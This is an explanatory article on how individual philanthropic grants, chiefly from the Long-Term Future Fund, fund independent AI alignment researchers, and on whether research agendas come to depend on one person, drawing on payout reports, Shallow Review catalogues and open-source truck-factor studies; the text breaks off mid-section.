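# Individual research grants and alignment agendas that depend on one person

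## How independent alignment researchers are funded

AI alignment, a part of AI safety, is research that tries to make AI systems act as their developers and users intend, and keep doing so when they become more capable than the people checking them. In its early years the field had few institutions. Small philanthropic grants, often of a few tens of thousands of dollars, let individual researchers work on it full time. Several of the lines of work they began came to depend on them so heavily that the work might stop if they did. It is an open question whether the grants caused that dependence, or whether alignment research at that stage would have depended on a few people however it was funded.

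A research agenda here means a set of problems, methods and aims that guides research over several years. It is larger than a project or a paper, and several organisations may share one. The Shallow Review, a yearly catalogue of technical AI safety research, sorted the work of 2025 into about 70 agendas. In *Methodology*, its editors say that a body of work can count as an agenda because of similar methods, similar aims, or "something sociological about leaders and collaborators". By the last criterion, an agenda can hold together mainly because people gather round someone. The editors consider Anthropic's Circuits work, a closely coordinated effort to reverse-engineer neural networks, to be at the coherent end of the range. At the other end they put "iterative alignment", an enormous body of work with no leader, whose contributors mostly do not think of themselves as a group. They also call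 the 2025 agendas less "charisma-based" than those of the year before, though some of that change may be due to their having reorganised the categories in the meantime.

### Four ways to pay for the work

Most alignment researchers have an employer. AI companies such as Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI employ safety teams. Nonprofit organisations use donations to hire staff; METR, which tests AI models for dangerous abilities, is one of the larger ones. University researchers usually work in a group led by a senior academic (the principal investigator), who wins grants that support doctoral students and postdoctoral researchers, while the university provides the building and handles payroll.

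The fourth way is an individual grant. A philanthropic fund awards money to a named person, usually as a salary for up to a year, and that person does research from home or a rented desk, with no employer. An independent researcher is someone who does research full time without a job at a university, company or research organisation.

These categories overlap. Vanessa Kosoy, who works on a mathematical approach called the learning-theoretic agenda, has received half her pay from an individual grant and half from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit. Governments have also begun employing alignment researchers, mainly through the UK's AI Security Institute.

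McAleese, in *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (2025), estimated that the equivalent of about 600 people working full-time were doing technical AI safety work, twice an earlier estimate for 2022. The underlying table lists 40 at Anthropic, 30 at Google DeepMind, 15 at OpenAI, 5 at Meta and 50 at the AI Security Institute. Its sixteen university entries add up to about 130. Most of the rest work at nonprofits and small companies.

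These numbers are rough. McAleese looked at team pages, LinkedIn profiles and published work, then made what he called an intuitive guess for each organisation. One reader replied that DeepMind's safety team had more than 40 people. Another noticed that each revision had raised the figures for past years, and suggested that the current total might be too low by half or more. The best available figure for 2026 is an extrapolation. McAleese found growth of 21% a year, and the Shallow Review gives around 20%. Either rate would put the technical field at a little over 700 people by late 2026.

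Independent researchers barely appear in this count because it lists organisations. It includes Steven Byrnes, who works alone on the safety of brain-like AI, as an organisation of one. Funders' spending gives a better idea of how many independent researchers there are. The Long-Term Future Fund, for years the best-known source of individual grants, estimated in *A qualitative case for LTFF* that $1 million pays for roughly ten person-years, divided between independent research and career transitions (grants that let people retrain or move into the field). At that rate, the fund could have supported about 90 people at a time in 2022 and early 2023, and just under 60 in the year after, if it had spent all its money this way, but it spent a good deal on other things. Other funders add to the number, but individuals on grants were probably a small part of the field by then, much smaller than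 the university groups.

### The funders

The Long-Term Future Fund was part of EA Funds, a set of donor-supported funds that grew out of effective altruism, a movement that seeks the most effective ways to do good. Between 2017 and its closure in August 2026, it made more than 820 grants worth just under $35 million, according to EA Funds. It considered requests for $1,000 to $500,000, and for much of that time anyone could apply whenever they wanted, without an introduction.

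Manifund gives budgets to people it calls regrantors, who can each make grants without a committee. Manifund (2025) advertised that in its 2025 programme, money would reach a grantee's bank account less than a week after a regrantor's recommendation. Regrantors can approach researchers who have not applied. They also fund organisations, and the largest grants on Manifund's own list include several of $100,000 to organisations, among them Apart Research and Forethought.

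Coefficient Giving, the foundation formerly called Open Philanthropy, is far larger than either, and much of its influence on individual grants has been indirect. In 2022, it provided about 45% of the Long-Term Future Fund's money. Its direct grants can be much larger. *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs* (Stan, 2026) describes a $36 million grant to Redwood Research, a nonprofit that works on keeping untrustworthy models under control, which is more than the Long-Term Future Fund gave out in total over nine years.

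Some funders pay only organisations. The Survival and Flourishing Fund allocated about $34 million in 2025, including about $29 million to AI, and its *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2025) lists organisations as the recipients. Longview Philanthropy's *Join 2000 people donating through the ECF* describes its Emerging Challenges Fund as pooling donations for organisations that Longview's staff have investigated. To get money from funders like these, an independent researcher has to found an organisation, join one, or find one willing to receive the grant.

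### An individual grant from application to expiry

John Wentworth's early career shows how grant funding worked around 2020. Wentworth studies agency, which is roughly what it means for a system to have goals and act on them. He left a job as a data scientist in late 2018, tried several things, and received his first grant from the Long-Term Future Fund about a year later. By 2021 he was 29, had no doctorate, and was making about $90,000 a year. He set his own agenda and published most of his work on the web forum LessWrong. A grant application took him about a day to write, and he got a decision in about a month.

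Applicants did months of unpaid preparation before spending a day writing the application. Those without a reputation or connections in the field had to explain in public what they thought the main problems were and why their approach might help. Byrnes spent over a year working on alignment in his spare time, with a full-time job and children, before applying. The fund turned him down but told him what was missing. Other funders then saw his application, and one offered him a grant some months later.

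One of the fund's managers investigated each application, and the managers then voted. Most of them did this part-time, alongside research or running organisations. Zhang, Parikh and colleagues explain in the fund's payout report for 2023 and 2024 that the managers leaned towards funding an application when one of them was very excited about it and the others were neutral. The managers thought one person's enthusiasm was a better sign of a possible large success than mild approval from everyone. The median applicant waited 29 days for an answer in 2022 and early 2023.

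The managers often judged the researcher more than the agenda. *April 2023*, the fund's previous payout report (Bergal, Zhang and colleagues, 2023), includes fund manager Oliver Habryka's reasons for a $220,000 grant to Alexander Turner, who was then studying how training shapes an AI system's values. Habryka strongly disagreed with the direction of most of Turner's alignment work. He still counted the grants to Turner among the fund's best in recent years, because Turner kept producing more insight than Habryka expected from directions he thought fruitless. In his write-up of Kosoy's $100,000 grant, Habryka said he had engaged little with the central agenda and had found nobody else who could explain it to him simply, so he relied on references and on her contributions to other discussions. A funder probably could not do much better with dense work that few people follow, but a grant made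 on those grounds would be hard to transfer to someone else.

Most of the money in such a grant is a stipend. Habryka usually started from the salary the person could earn in industry, less 30%. He also thought self-employed people should get 20% to 40% more than an employee, to cover health insurance, payroll taxes and administration, which an employer would normally handle. Applied one after the other, the two adjustments give between 84% and 98% of the industry salary. Actual stipends varied widely. Turner's $220,000 was for one year. Kosoy's $100,000 covered half her stipend for two years, which implies a full stipend of about $100,000 a year. Robert Miles, who makes videos about AI safety, asked for $71,000. A grant could also include travel, office space or computing time.

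Grantees have to arrange whatever an employer would have provided, including a pension and sick pay, and they have no income after the last payment. In France, where self-employment can make it difficult to rent a flat or get a loan, one independent researcher took his money through a nonprofit, which handled the taxes and gave him a proper contract. Such intermediaries, known as fiscal sponsors, also exist in the United States. They handle the paperwork but don't provide a supervisor or a colleague in the same office who knows the work. When the Long-Term Future Fund's managers paid for Gabriel Mukobi's master's degree at Stanford, they considered it a point in the degree's favour that universities offer more social support and better safeguards for mental health than independent research does.

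Stipends commonly lasted six months or a year, so Kosoy's two-year grant was long. When a grant ended, the researcher applied again, and the managers judged the application against the fund's current standard. Funding could be renewed for years this way, but the fund made no commitment beyond the current grant. Logan Smith, who worked with collaborators on sparse autoencoders (a technique for finding interpretable features inside language models), received $40,000 every six months for two years, or about $160,000 in total. Turner received three grants of about $30,000 between 2020 and 2022, one of which supplemented a fellowship at a Berkeley research centre. A share in a team grant followed, and then the full-time stipend.

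An application could also fail for reasons unrelated to the work. The fund raised its bar at the end of 2022, after the cryptocurrency exchange FTX collapsed and took a large source of donations with it. Bergal and colleagues estimated that the new bar would have ruled out 28% of the grants the fund had made earlier that year. In mid-2023, the managers put roughly the bottom 40% of the grants that cleared the bar on hold because they lacked cash. *The grant decision boundary*, a list of lightly fictionalised cases that the fund had narrowly accepted or rejected, includes a six-month stipend to continue independent safety research. A researcher in that position might have had at most six months' notice of losing their funding, even if their work was no worse than before.

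Others left grant funding for jobs. Zhang and colleagues believed that Anthropic had hired some of the independent researchers the fund had paid to work on sparse autoencoders.

### What the Long-Term Future Fund paid for

The two payout reports cover 27 months, which account for more than half of all the fund's grants and about half of its total spending. In the table, a desk rejection is an application refused without a full evaluation.

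| | January 2022 to April 2023 | May 2023 to March 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Grants paid | 327 | 141 |
| Total paid | $12.16 million | $5.36 million |
| Average grant | about $37,000 | about $38,000 |
| Acceptance rate, all applications | 37.4% | 19.3% |
| Acceptance rate without desk rejections | 50.0% | 23.7% |

The fund's acceptance rate fell by almost half, while its average grant hardly changed. The fund had less money and gave it to fewer people. Application numbers don't explain the drop, since the fund received 69 a month in 2022, 90 a month in early 2023, and 75 a month in the later period. At the fund's rate of about $100,000 per person-year, the average grant would pay for between four and five months of one person's time.

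That average covers very different kinds of grants, and not all 468 were research salaries. In the first period the fund gave $316,000 to SERI MATS, an eight-week mentoring programme, $200,000 to three founders building a forecasting website, and smaller sums for a podcast and for meetups of a blog's readers. The seven grants that Zhang and colleagues described at length total about $360,000. Of that, $57,000 went on stipends for independent research, $40,000 of it to Smith and the rest to an anonymous biosecurity researcher. The other five grants paid for tuition, computing time, websites, videos and rewriting finished work for academic journals. The managers picked the seven to show the range of what they did, so stipends' share of them is a poor guide to the fund's overall spending. The fund's rule of thumb, which divides person-years between independent research and career transitions,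 suggests that salaries took a much larger share.

Effective Ventures Foundation (UK), the charity that housed EA Funds, granted £756,219 to 224 individuals in the year to June 2025, down from £1.68 million to 241 individuals the year before, according to its *Trustees' Report and Financial Statements* (2025). The average per person fell from about £7,000 to about £3,400. Institutions received £12.7 million in the later year, and a grant to a researcher paid through a fiscal sponsor would presumably be counted there. The figures combine all of the charity's projects, so they do not show how much went to alignment research, and they leave out its American sister organisation, which also handled donations to the fund. Still, with averages this low, most payments to individuals must have been for something much smaller than a year's salary.

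### Closure and succession in 2025 and 2026

The fund's last two years were irregular. In early 2025 it ran an application round with a fixed deadline of 15 February. *Quick nudge to apply to the LTFF grant round (closing on Saturday)* (2025) invited applications for, among other things, seed money for new organisations, career transitions, and work in areas that Open Philanthropy had recently stopped funding. EA Funds then stopped processing new grant recommendations in June and July 2025, during its merger with the Centre for Effective Altruism. Anyone who applied after 9 May had to wait until August at the earliest for the process to begin. The delay was a nuisance for organisations with reserves, but a researcher whose stipend ran out in June would have needed savings or another funder.

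The managers closed the fund in August 2026. Caleb Parikh, its outgoing lead, explained why in *Closing the LTFF, Spending Down Funds, and a New AI Fund*. Few others made grants in AI safety when the fund began in 2017, but by 2026 several funders ran large programmes, including some for career transitions. The managers also had other work they thought more valuable. The third reason was that grants to individuals were among the kinds that created the most legal complexity for the host charity. They took disproportionate time, and Parikh found himself limiting what he would consider to fit the charity's operations. He presented this as his own preference about trade-offs, and added that the successor fund can still make such grants and that its hosts are working on the operational difficulties.

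About $3.7 million was left. The managers kept control of three-quarters of it, to spend on existing applications and through Lightcone Commons, a new joint funding platform. The rest became a seed grant for the successor, the Transformative AI Fund. The managers did not pass on the old name because, Parikh explained, the fund's record mostly reflected the judgement of particular people, and a new team ought to earn its own. The charity evaluator Giving What We Can took the same view in *Our plans for the Risks and Resilience Fund* and did not carry its assessment of the old fund over to the new one. So the fund, which had supported individual researchers for nine years, itself depended on a handful of people. Giving What We Can also reported that Longview was closing the Emerging Challenges Fund.

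The Transformative AI Fund has a full-time team and accepts applications from individuals at any time. According to EA Funds' *Transformative AI Fund*, grants typically run from $10,000 to $150,000 and rarely exceed $300,000. But the emphasis has moved, with EA Funds arguing when it announced the fund that the field has plenty of ways to find and develop people but too few organisations able to hire them. The fund's main aim is to support work at its start, which a first stipend fits more obviously than a fifth renewal for someone's long-running agenda.

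### The money from AI company shares

This change of emphasis stems from the expectation of much more money. Stan reported in September 2026 that Alexander Berger, who runs Coefficient Giving, expects AI wealth to add roughly $40 billion a year to American philanthropy. Berger's projection assumed that Anthropic and OpenAI would list their shares. Nan Ransohoff of the payments company Stripe had earlier estimated $37 billion to $100 billion a year. Olson (2026), in *How AI giants will reshape global philanthropy*, expects the two listings to create the largest charitable organisations in the world.

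Anthropic went public in November 2026. Its seven co-founders say they will give away 80% of their equity, which *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall* (Pollard, 2026) values at $112 billion at the offer price. The company also plans to put 5% of its shares into a public benefit fund, and many employees now hold enough stock to become substantial donors. Nobody knows how much of this will go to AI safety, and charities working on extreme poverty and animal welfare also hope to receive some of it. But the total is so large that AI safety's share hardly matters for individual grants. At $40 billion a year, philanthropy from AI wealth would spend as much in a little over an hour as the Long-Term Future Fund paid out from May 2023 to March 2024.

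Money on that scale would remove the shortage that led the fund to halve its acceptance rate, but it might not lead to more or longer individual grants. A donor cannot easily place a billion dollars in $40,000 stipends that each need their own evaluation and legal paperwork, and EA Funds expects the shortage to shift from money to organisations that can absorb it. Funders who follow that reasoning will pay for teams. Some people who would once have lived from grant to grant will find salaried jobs on those teams, and others will find it easier to start their own organisations.

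Little of this had reached researchers by the end of 2026. Pollard notes that many Anthropic employees cannot sell or give away most of their shares until the spring. Lightcone Commons, which can also pay individuals, expects to distribute between $15 million and $25 million in its first round. The Transformative AI Fund started with about $1 million, enough to pay ten people for a year at its predecessor's rate.

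## What makes an agenda depend on one person

An agenda is person-bound if work on it would stop, or nearly stop, when one particular person left. That person might take another job, fall ill, run out of money or lose interest. Nobody can confirm that an agenda is person-bound while the person is still working on it, so a funder who wants to know in advance has to rely on indirect evidence.

Papers that were nearly finished will still come out after a leader has gone, and a new person may need months to get started. A year or two without results is therefore better evidence of dependence on the leader than a few quiet months. An agenda has continuity if other people keep working on its problems, even if they use different methods and nobody has replaced the leader. Succession also requires someone who can lead the work and has the money to do it.

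### Signs of dependence

The easiest sign of dependence to count is one author's share of an agenda's output. Tiling agents is an agenda about how an AI system could modify itself without losing its goals. Arb Research's *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025* (2025) lists four outputs for it, two of them by the theorist Abram Demski. Brain-like AGI safety is Byrnes's attempt to work out how the brain produces social instincts and whether AI could have something similar. *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2024* (2024) lists three outputs for it, all by Byrnes.

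A count like this can overstate or understate how much an agenda depends on one person. A prolific leader may have colleagues who could continue the work, and a low share may only mean that the list includes loosely related work. In 2025, at least three of the six outputs under Byrnes's agenda were by other people. One was Seth Herd's piece on deliberation and review in AI systems, which does not obviously help find the brain circuits Byrnes is looking for, and which Herd would probably have written even without Byrnes's agenda.

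A stronger sign of dependence is that nobody else can state the agenda's next problem and explain why it should come before the others. Leaders often don't write that judgement down. Habryka could not find anyone to explain Kosoy's central agenda to him in simple terms, which is a warning of this kind. Learning someone else's agenda is slow even for specialists. One commenter on the 2023 edition, *shallow review of live agendas in alignment and safety*, had written opinionated accounts of other people's agendas about three times, and each took something like 100 hours. That was only enough to set out the disagreement clearly, and taking over an agenda would presumably take much longer.

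Even someone who understands the work cannot do much of it without pay, so it matters whether anyone else has money to work on the agenda and where that money comes from. A collaborator paid from the leader's grant may have to stop when the leader does, while one with a separate grant or a job could continue.

The best evidence that an agenda does not depend on one person is that others already publish on it without its leader. Natural abstractions is the study of whether different minds, human or artificial, tend to arrive at the same concepts for describing the world. Wentworth is its best-known proponent, but he is listed as an author of only one of the ten outputs that Arb Research found for 2025. Sam Eisenstat and Fernando Rosas have each done their own work on the agenda. Another of the ten is a machine-learning paper by Minyoung Huh and colleagues on whether neural networks converge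 on similar representations, a question they could pursue without Wentworth. Research on the general problem would very likely continue if he left. It is less clear that anyone besides his collaborator David Lorell would continue his particular approach.

Byrnes's agenda comes closest to showing every sign. Demski's is harder to judge, partly because he also works on related agendas and could leave this one without leaving the field. In a remark that Arb Research reprinted, Demski said that over his decade in AI safety, research partners had tended to drift apart as they came to disagree about what was worth pursuing. He thought this had begun to reverse in 2025. If he is right about the earlier years, some researchers ended up working alone because they no longer agreed with their original partners.

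### The truck factor

An agenda that depends on one person has what software engineers call a truck factor, or bus factor, of one. A project's truck factor is the smallest number of developers whose loss would put it in serious trouble. OpenSSL, a cryptography library used by two-thirds of web servers, had a single maintainer until 2014, when a serious bug called Heartbleed was discovered in it.

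In *On the abandonment and survival of open source projects*, Avelino, Constantinou and colleagues (2019) studied what happens to a project when its core developers leave. They started with the 500 most popular projects on the code-hosting site GitHub in each of six programming languages. After they removed those with too little history, a damaged record or no real software, 1,932 remained. They estimated who knew each file best from who had created it and who had changed it most. They defined a project's core developers as the smallest group who were, between them, the main contributors to at least half its files, and repeated the calculation for every year of the project's life. They treated a developer as gone if that person's last contribution came at least a year before the project's most recent one.

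Of the projects, 57% had one core developer and another 25% had two. Sixteen percent (315 projects) had lost all their core developers at least once. Of these, 128 (41%) survived, meaning that at least one new person contributed enough to become a core developer. In 86% of the survivors only one new core developer appeared, so most of them were again relying on one person. Of the recoveries, 64% took place within a year of the loss and only 12% after more than two years. In just over half the surviving projects, all the new core developers had already contributed something before the old ones left.

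Avelino and colleagues then wrote to the new core developers, and 33 replied. Seventeen said they had stepped in because they were using the software themselves, which was the most common reason. Twelve said that friendly and active maintainers had helped them. The obstacles they mentioned most were lack of time and difficulty getting permission to change the main copy of the code.

A project with several core developers can still lose all of them. The Point Cloud Library, a large project for processing three-dimensional scans, had six, along with financial support from a nonprofit organisation. The nonprofit's website and social media accounts fell silent in 2014, and by mid-2015 all six developers had stopped contributing. Avelino and colleagues do not establish a causal link between the two. But a truck factor of six is a count of separate departures, and people who depend on the same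 source of support can easily leave at about the same time.

Ordinary projects fare worse. Nourry, Kondo and colleagues (2024), in *Myth*, repeated the study on 36,464 projects, requiring only 20 stars (GitHub's equivalent of a bookmark) and ten contributors. About 90% of the projects had lost all their core developers at least once, and only 27% of those had recovered. In 96% of the recoveries, a single developer revived the project. Popularity probably explains much of the difference, since a widely used project has more people with a reason to rescue it. The counting rules may also explain some of it. The earlier study counted a developer as gone only if someone else contributed at least a year later, so it would not have counted a project that went silent as a loss.

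The two studies also differ on which projects recover. In the earlier one, surviving projects were younger than those that died (a median age of about three years versus four) and had fewer developers. Nourry and colleagues found that survivors were older and had more contributors. A funder could not use either result to predict which research agendas will outlast their leaders.

Neither survival rate applies to alignment research, because software is easier to maintain without its author than an unfinished theory is. Software keeps running after its author leaves, and its users notice when it breaks. They can fix one fault without deciding where the project should go next. A half-built theory of agency has few such users, and fixing it usually requires the next idea. The people most likely to continue it are researchers whose own work builds on it, and an agenda that depends on one person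 has few of them.

Counting authorship works less well for research than for software. Whoever wrote most of a program's files probably knows the program best, but counting papers and blog posts would rank someone who wrote twenty summaries of an idea above the person who came up with it.

Research should also sometimes stop. Among the 187 software projects that did not recover, Avelino and colleagues found only one that described itself as complete, and it still received bug fixes. A research agenda, by contrast, can end because somebody solved its problem or showed that the approach could not work, and then the leader's departure does no harm. The departure is a loss only if people who understand the problem still think it worth pursuing and nobody is pursuing it.

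Research is easier to take over than an open-source project in one respect. Nobody needs permission to write a follow-up paper, whereas five of the new developers in the survey had trouble getting access to the code. But many open-source developers contribute in their free time, and few people could run a research agenda that way for long.

The comparison shows that dependence on one person is common in work that was not funded by philanthropic grants to individuals. So the fact that several alignment agendas each depend on one person is not, by itself, evidence that their funding caused it.

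### Small, unpopular, founder-led or credited to one name

Several other kinds of agenda look from outside as if they depend on one person, and the simplest is a small one. Arb Research estimated that four full-time equivalents (FTEs) work on human inductive biases, which looks for connections between how people and AI systems learn. That is about the size of Kosoy's agenda. But the papers come from separate groups working on different questions, such as how machines and people represent images, or how to teach a model to make sensible exceptions to a rule. If Lukas Muttenthaler, the first researcher named, gave it up, the other groups would have little reason to stop. They would have much more reason to stop if they all needed his guidance.

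An unpopular agenda attracts few researchers, but it may not depend on any one of them. The Alignment Research Center (ARC) is trying to turn explanations of a neural network's behaviour into formal mathematics, so that researchers can predict when the network will do something unusual. The Shallow Review estimated that between one and ten FTEs worked on this in both 2024 and 2025, although ARC had announced $1.7 million in funding. Paul Christiano, who founded ARC, had moved to the US government's AI Safety Institute by 2024, and five or six other researchers were carrying on the theory work. One of them, David Matolcsi, later wrote an account of the obstacles facing the agenda, so Christiano was evidently not the only person who could explain its unsolved problems.

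Founder-led agendas still take their direction from the people who started them. Developmental interpretability studies how structure forms inside a neural network during training, and its main organisation is Timaeus. All four people named in the 2023 edition were still there in 2025. By then, though, Arb Research estimated that 10 to 50 full-time equivalents were working on the agenda, and found 14 outputs by a wide range of authors. Losing any one founder would hurt, but paid researchers who know the subject would remain.

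Sometimes an agenda seems to depend on one person only because his collaborators aren't listed. In causal abstractions, researchers test whether a neural network carries out a simpler algorithm that people can understand. *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2024* lists only Atticus Geiger under this agenda, while the next year's edition lists seven people. Two of those added, Christopher Potts and Thomas Icard, had written a paper with Geiger that was already in the 2023 edition, so the 2024 entry left out existing collaborators.

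### Agendas in the Shallow Reviews

The table lists selected entries from the three editions. ARIA is a British government agency that funds speculative research, the Astera Institute is a private science funder, and EleutherAI is a nonprofit research group. A missing year does not mean an agenda was inactive that year.

| Agenda | Edition | Names given | Funders given | FTEs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
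| Brain-like AGI safety | 2023 | Byrnes | Astera Institute | 1 |
| Brain-like AGI safety | 2024 | Byrnes | Astera Institute | 1 |
| Brain-like AGI safety | 2025 | Byrnes | Astera Institute | 1–5 |
| Learning-theoretic agenda | 2024 | Kosoy, "Diffractor" | EA Funds, Survival and Flourishing Fund, ARIA | 3 |
| Learning-theoretic agenda | 2025 | Kosoy, "Diffractor", Szücs | Survival and Flourishing Fund, ARIA, AI Security Institute, Coefficient Giving | 3 |
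| Natural abstractions | 2024 | Wentworth, Lorell, Colognese, Eisenstat | EA Funds | 1–10 |
| Natural abstractions | 2025 | The same four, Rosas | None | 1–10 |
| Tiling agents | 2025 | Demski | None | 1–10 |
| Developmental interpretability | 2023 | Hoogland, Murfet, van Wingerden, Gietelink Oldenziel | Manifund | 10 |
| Developmental interpretability | 2024 | The same four, Wang | Manifund, Survival and Flourishing Fund, EA Funds | "10+?" |
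| Developmental interpretability | 2025 | The same five | Manifund, Survival and Flourishing Fund, EA Funds | 10–50 |
| Causal abstractions | 2023 | Geiger, Jenner | "?" | "?" |
| Causal abstractions | 2024 | Geiger | Open Philanthropy | 1–10 |
| Causal abstractions | 2025 | Geiger and six others | Academic groups, Google DeepMind, Goodfire | 10–30 |
| Scientist AI | 2025 | Bengio, Kaddar | ARIA, Gates Foundation and four others | 1–10 |
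| Weak-to-strong generalization | 2024 | Belrose and seven others | AI companies, EleutherAI's funders | 10–50 |
| Weak-to-strong generalization | 2025 | Belrose, Engels, Baek | AI companies, EleutherAI's funders | 2–20 |
| Human inductive biases | 2025 | Muttenthaler, Delfosse | Google DeepMind, academic groups | 4 |

Agendas that don't depend on philanthropy can also have few people. Weak-to-strong generalization, which uses weaker AI models to supervise stronger ones, has money from AI companies but may have had as few as two FTEs in 2025. Scientist AI, a plan to build powerful AI that models the world without acting in it, has six funders but only two named people. One is Yoshua Bengio, among the most famous researchers in the field. His reputation must make it easier to raise money and hire people, but that does not mean anyone else could direct the work.

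The three entries with a single name, out of about 70 agendas in the 2025 edition, show more of a pattern, since none has a company or a university among its funders. They are Byrnes's, Demski's, and a miscellaneous heading for work on corrigibility, meaning an AI system's willingness to accept correction. But only one of the nine outputs under the corrigibility heading is credited to Jeremy Gillen, the person named, so it is hardly his agenda. The other two are both mainly conceptual work that one person can do without much computing power. Two cases are too few to separate the effect of the funding from the effect of the subject.

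The FTE estimates are too coarse to show whether an agenda depends on one person. A range of one to ten FTEs could describe one isolated researcher or a healthy team. The editors spent about an hour on each entry in 2024 and about two hours in 2025. Byrnes's figure went from 1 to 1–5 although he was still the only person named, so the change may reflect a wider category rather than new colleagues. Alex Altair, who leads a small group working on the mathematics of agency, wrote in with his own figure of two people, averaged over 2024.

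The 2024 edition at first left out Byrnes, and the editors restored him after he pointed out the omission in a comment. The smallest agendas depend most on corrections like this. Had Byrnes not noticed, a reader comparing editions might have concluded that his agenda had ended. The editors warn in *Methodology* that leaving out a researcher is not strong evidence about that person's relevance.

The 2023 edition also had a low bar for inclusion. Gavin, who co-wrote it, explained that an agenda qualified if he had heard of it and at least one person had recently been working on it. He expected the post to contain more than ten inaccurate claims. One version has an entry for Victor Levoso, who had $86,000 to find out whether a particular kind of Google model learns by trial and error while it is running. That was one person's work, but it looks more like a project than an agenda, and nobody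 would expect it to have a successor.

Some apparent changes come from how the editors sorted the work. Altair's group had its own entry in 2024, with $60,000 from the Long-Term Future Fund. In 2025, Altair is one of eight names under the broad heading "agent foundations". Weak-to-strong generalization seems to have shrunk. Seven of its eight names from 2024 are missing in 2025, but several of those people appear under other headings. The editors had by then made their categories less "charisma-based", so an agenda that once carried a person's name could be merged into a larger one without anybody stopping work. The lists of outputs have also had errors. A reader of the 2025 edition found three invented titles attached to real links under one company's entry, and the list now has the correct titles.

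The information about funders is the weakest part. In 2025 the editors stopped collecting the sums that funders had announced publicly, and many entries list no funder. The entry for natural abstractions listed EA Funds in 2024 and no funder in 2025, which could mean that a grant ended or that nobody filled in the field. Another entry, in *shallow review of live agendas in alignment and safety*, recorded an individual grant as support from an employer. It credited MIRI with funding a piece of work, but the researcher corrected it, explaining that he had cut his hours at MIRI to do the work and that the Long-Term Future Fund paid him several months afterwards. Even an accurate list of funders would not distinguish a salaried post from a grant to a named person, since the same foundation can pay for both.

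## The argument that individual grants cause the dependence

If individual grants make agendas depend on one person, they must do it by keeping other people from learning the work or from being able to afford to do it. The argument has four premises:

1. The money goes to a person, and it stops when that person loses interest in the agenda.
2. It pays for nobody else who could learn the work.
3. Renewal depends on the grantee's own results, so grantees gain nothing from teaching, documentation or handover.
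4. No institution has a duty, or much reason, to appoint a successor.

Fund managers and grantees have publicly described parts of this argument, mostly how grants work. Conclusions about whether an agenda survives are usually inferences from those descriptions.

### The money goes to a person

When a grantee takes a job or changes subject, no budget remains for the agenda. Anyone who wanted to continue it would have to apply as a newcomer and persuade a funder that they could do the work.

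Renewals also depend on the person. When the Long-Term Future Fund (2020) took questions from the public, Adam Gleave, then a fund manager, said the fund was happy to renew a grant if the applicant had made strong progress and the managers still thought independent work was the applicant's best option. Both conditions concern the applicant, so a manager who thought a grantee would now do better at a company would have a reason to refuse, even if the agenda still needed work. Gleave expected most grants not to be renewals, because many paid for retraining or one-off projects.

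In *Some advice on independent research*, Marius Hobbhahn, who did independent research alongside his doctorate, described what he thought usually happened. A researcher wins a grant with a plausible proposal, runs into obstacles and narrows the project, then narrows it again. As the money runs out, the researcher publishes an unfinished piece and moves on. This is his impression, and he did not count cases. But if he is right, people often leave a problem just when they have learned what makes it hard.

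Some grantees leave because they cannot get more money. One researcher, whom Paul Christiano had funded personally, wrote in *I'm leaving AI alignment* that the results had not been obviously good enough for Christiano to continue the funding. The researcher also had not got to know people who could have vouched for them to other funders. There were few other funders to try. The Long-Term Future Fund described itself as the most obvious place to apply for much technical safety research, and sometimes the only one. EA Funds has since acknowledged that applicants who cannot get money in time may choose a doctorate or a secure job instead.

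However, employees also lose interest in their work. A researcher can also take an agenda to a better place, as some of the grantees working on sparse autoencoders apparently did when they joined Anthropic. The end of their grants was probably good for the work. A grantee's departure ends an agenda only if nobody else has both the knowledge and the money to continue it, so it matters a lot whether the grant could have paid for someone else to learn the work.

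### It pays for nobody who could learn the work

Gleave said the only successful ways he had seen to teach research were forms of apprenticeship, such as doctorates, residencies and working in a team with more experienced researchers. A grant that covers only one salary has no money to pay an apprentice.

A university group does have apprentices, but they are not cheap. Zhang, Parikh and colleagues (2024), in *Long-Term Future Fund March 2024 payout recommendations*, list an $82,298 stipend for Samuel Brown to do twelve months of alignment research. They also give the amounts of the grant for Gabriel Mukobi's tuition at Stanford and a small grant for renting processors. ARM Fund's *Grants* lists an older payment that the same grantmakers recommended, to set up computing for David Krueger's alignment group at Cambridge. The table compares these with Brown's stipend.

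| Grant | Amount | What $82,298 would cover |
|---|---|---|
| Independent researcher's stipend, 12 months | $82,298 | One researcher for a year |
| Tuition support at Stanford, 9 months | $40,680 | Two students' tuition for an academic year |
| Rented processors for one paper | $1,500 | About 55 such papers |
| Start-up computing for a university group | $200,000 | 41% of the cost |

Suppose a donor spent Brown's stipend on one student at Stanford. Tuition would take $40,680 and a modest amount of computing $1,500. That would leave $40,118 for the student's living costs and for overhead, the percentage a university adds for buildings and administration. If the university charged overhead at a rate *r* on everything except tuition, the student's stipend would be

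$41,618 ÷ (1 + *r*) − $1,500.

The student would get about $40,100 with no overhead, $31,800 with 25% overhead, and $26,200 with 50%. These overhead rates are illustrations, and a doctoral student or a cheaper university would change the other figures. But the money would pay for roughly one student for one academic year, and only if someone else paid the supervisor.

So a university does not get more people for the same money. The donor pays for a learner instead of an expert, which works because the expert already has a salary. Paying for both would cost about $165,000 a year, which a funder could give as an individual grant without involving a university. That grant would be only slightly above the typical range EA Funds gives for its new fund.

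The Long-Term Future Fund sometimes paid for more than one person's time. Its $121,575 grant to Robert Miles included about $50,000 for contractors and other expenses. Miles makes videos, so his contractors were not learning a research agenda, but a theorist could have hired an assistant on the same terms. In a 2020 question-and-answer session about the fund, Oliver Habryka said that much of the work he wanted to fund suited researchers applying for themselves "or maybe small teams around them". Another answer in that session, to a question about how to spend a billion dollars, was to give about 20 of the best people at least $10 million each so that they could "build an exoskeleton around them". The managers knew that a lone researcher could use more help, but together they were giving out about $1.5 million a year at the time.

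Money for an assistant would not always end the dependence on one person. In *How to turn money into AI safety?*, the alignment researcher Charlie Steiner discussed how the field could train more people. He told a commenter that he had enough untested ideas about language models to keep perhaps one person busy, but that he could not lay out a long-term vision very well for others to follow. Someone in that position could employ an assistant for a year and still have no successor.

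The usual individual grant does not pay for a learner, which is a result of its size and what funders include in it. Funders could change both and still pay a named person.

### Renewal depends on the grantee's own results

A grantee who teaches one day a week has a fifth less time for the work that managers will read before deciding whether to renew the grant. A professor faces less of this conflict because a student's papers usually count towards the professor's record too.

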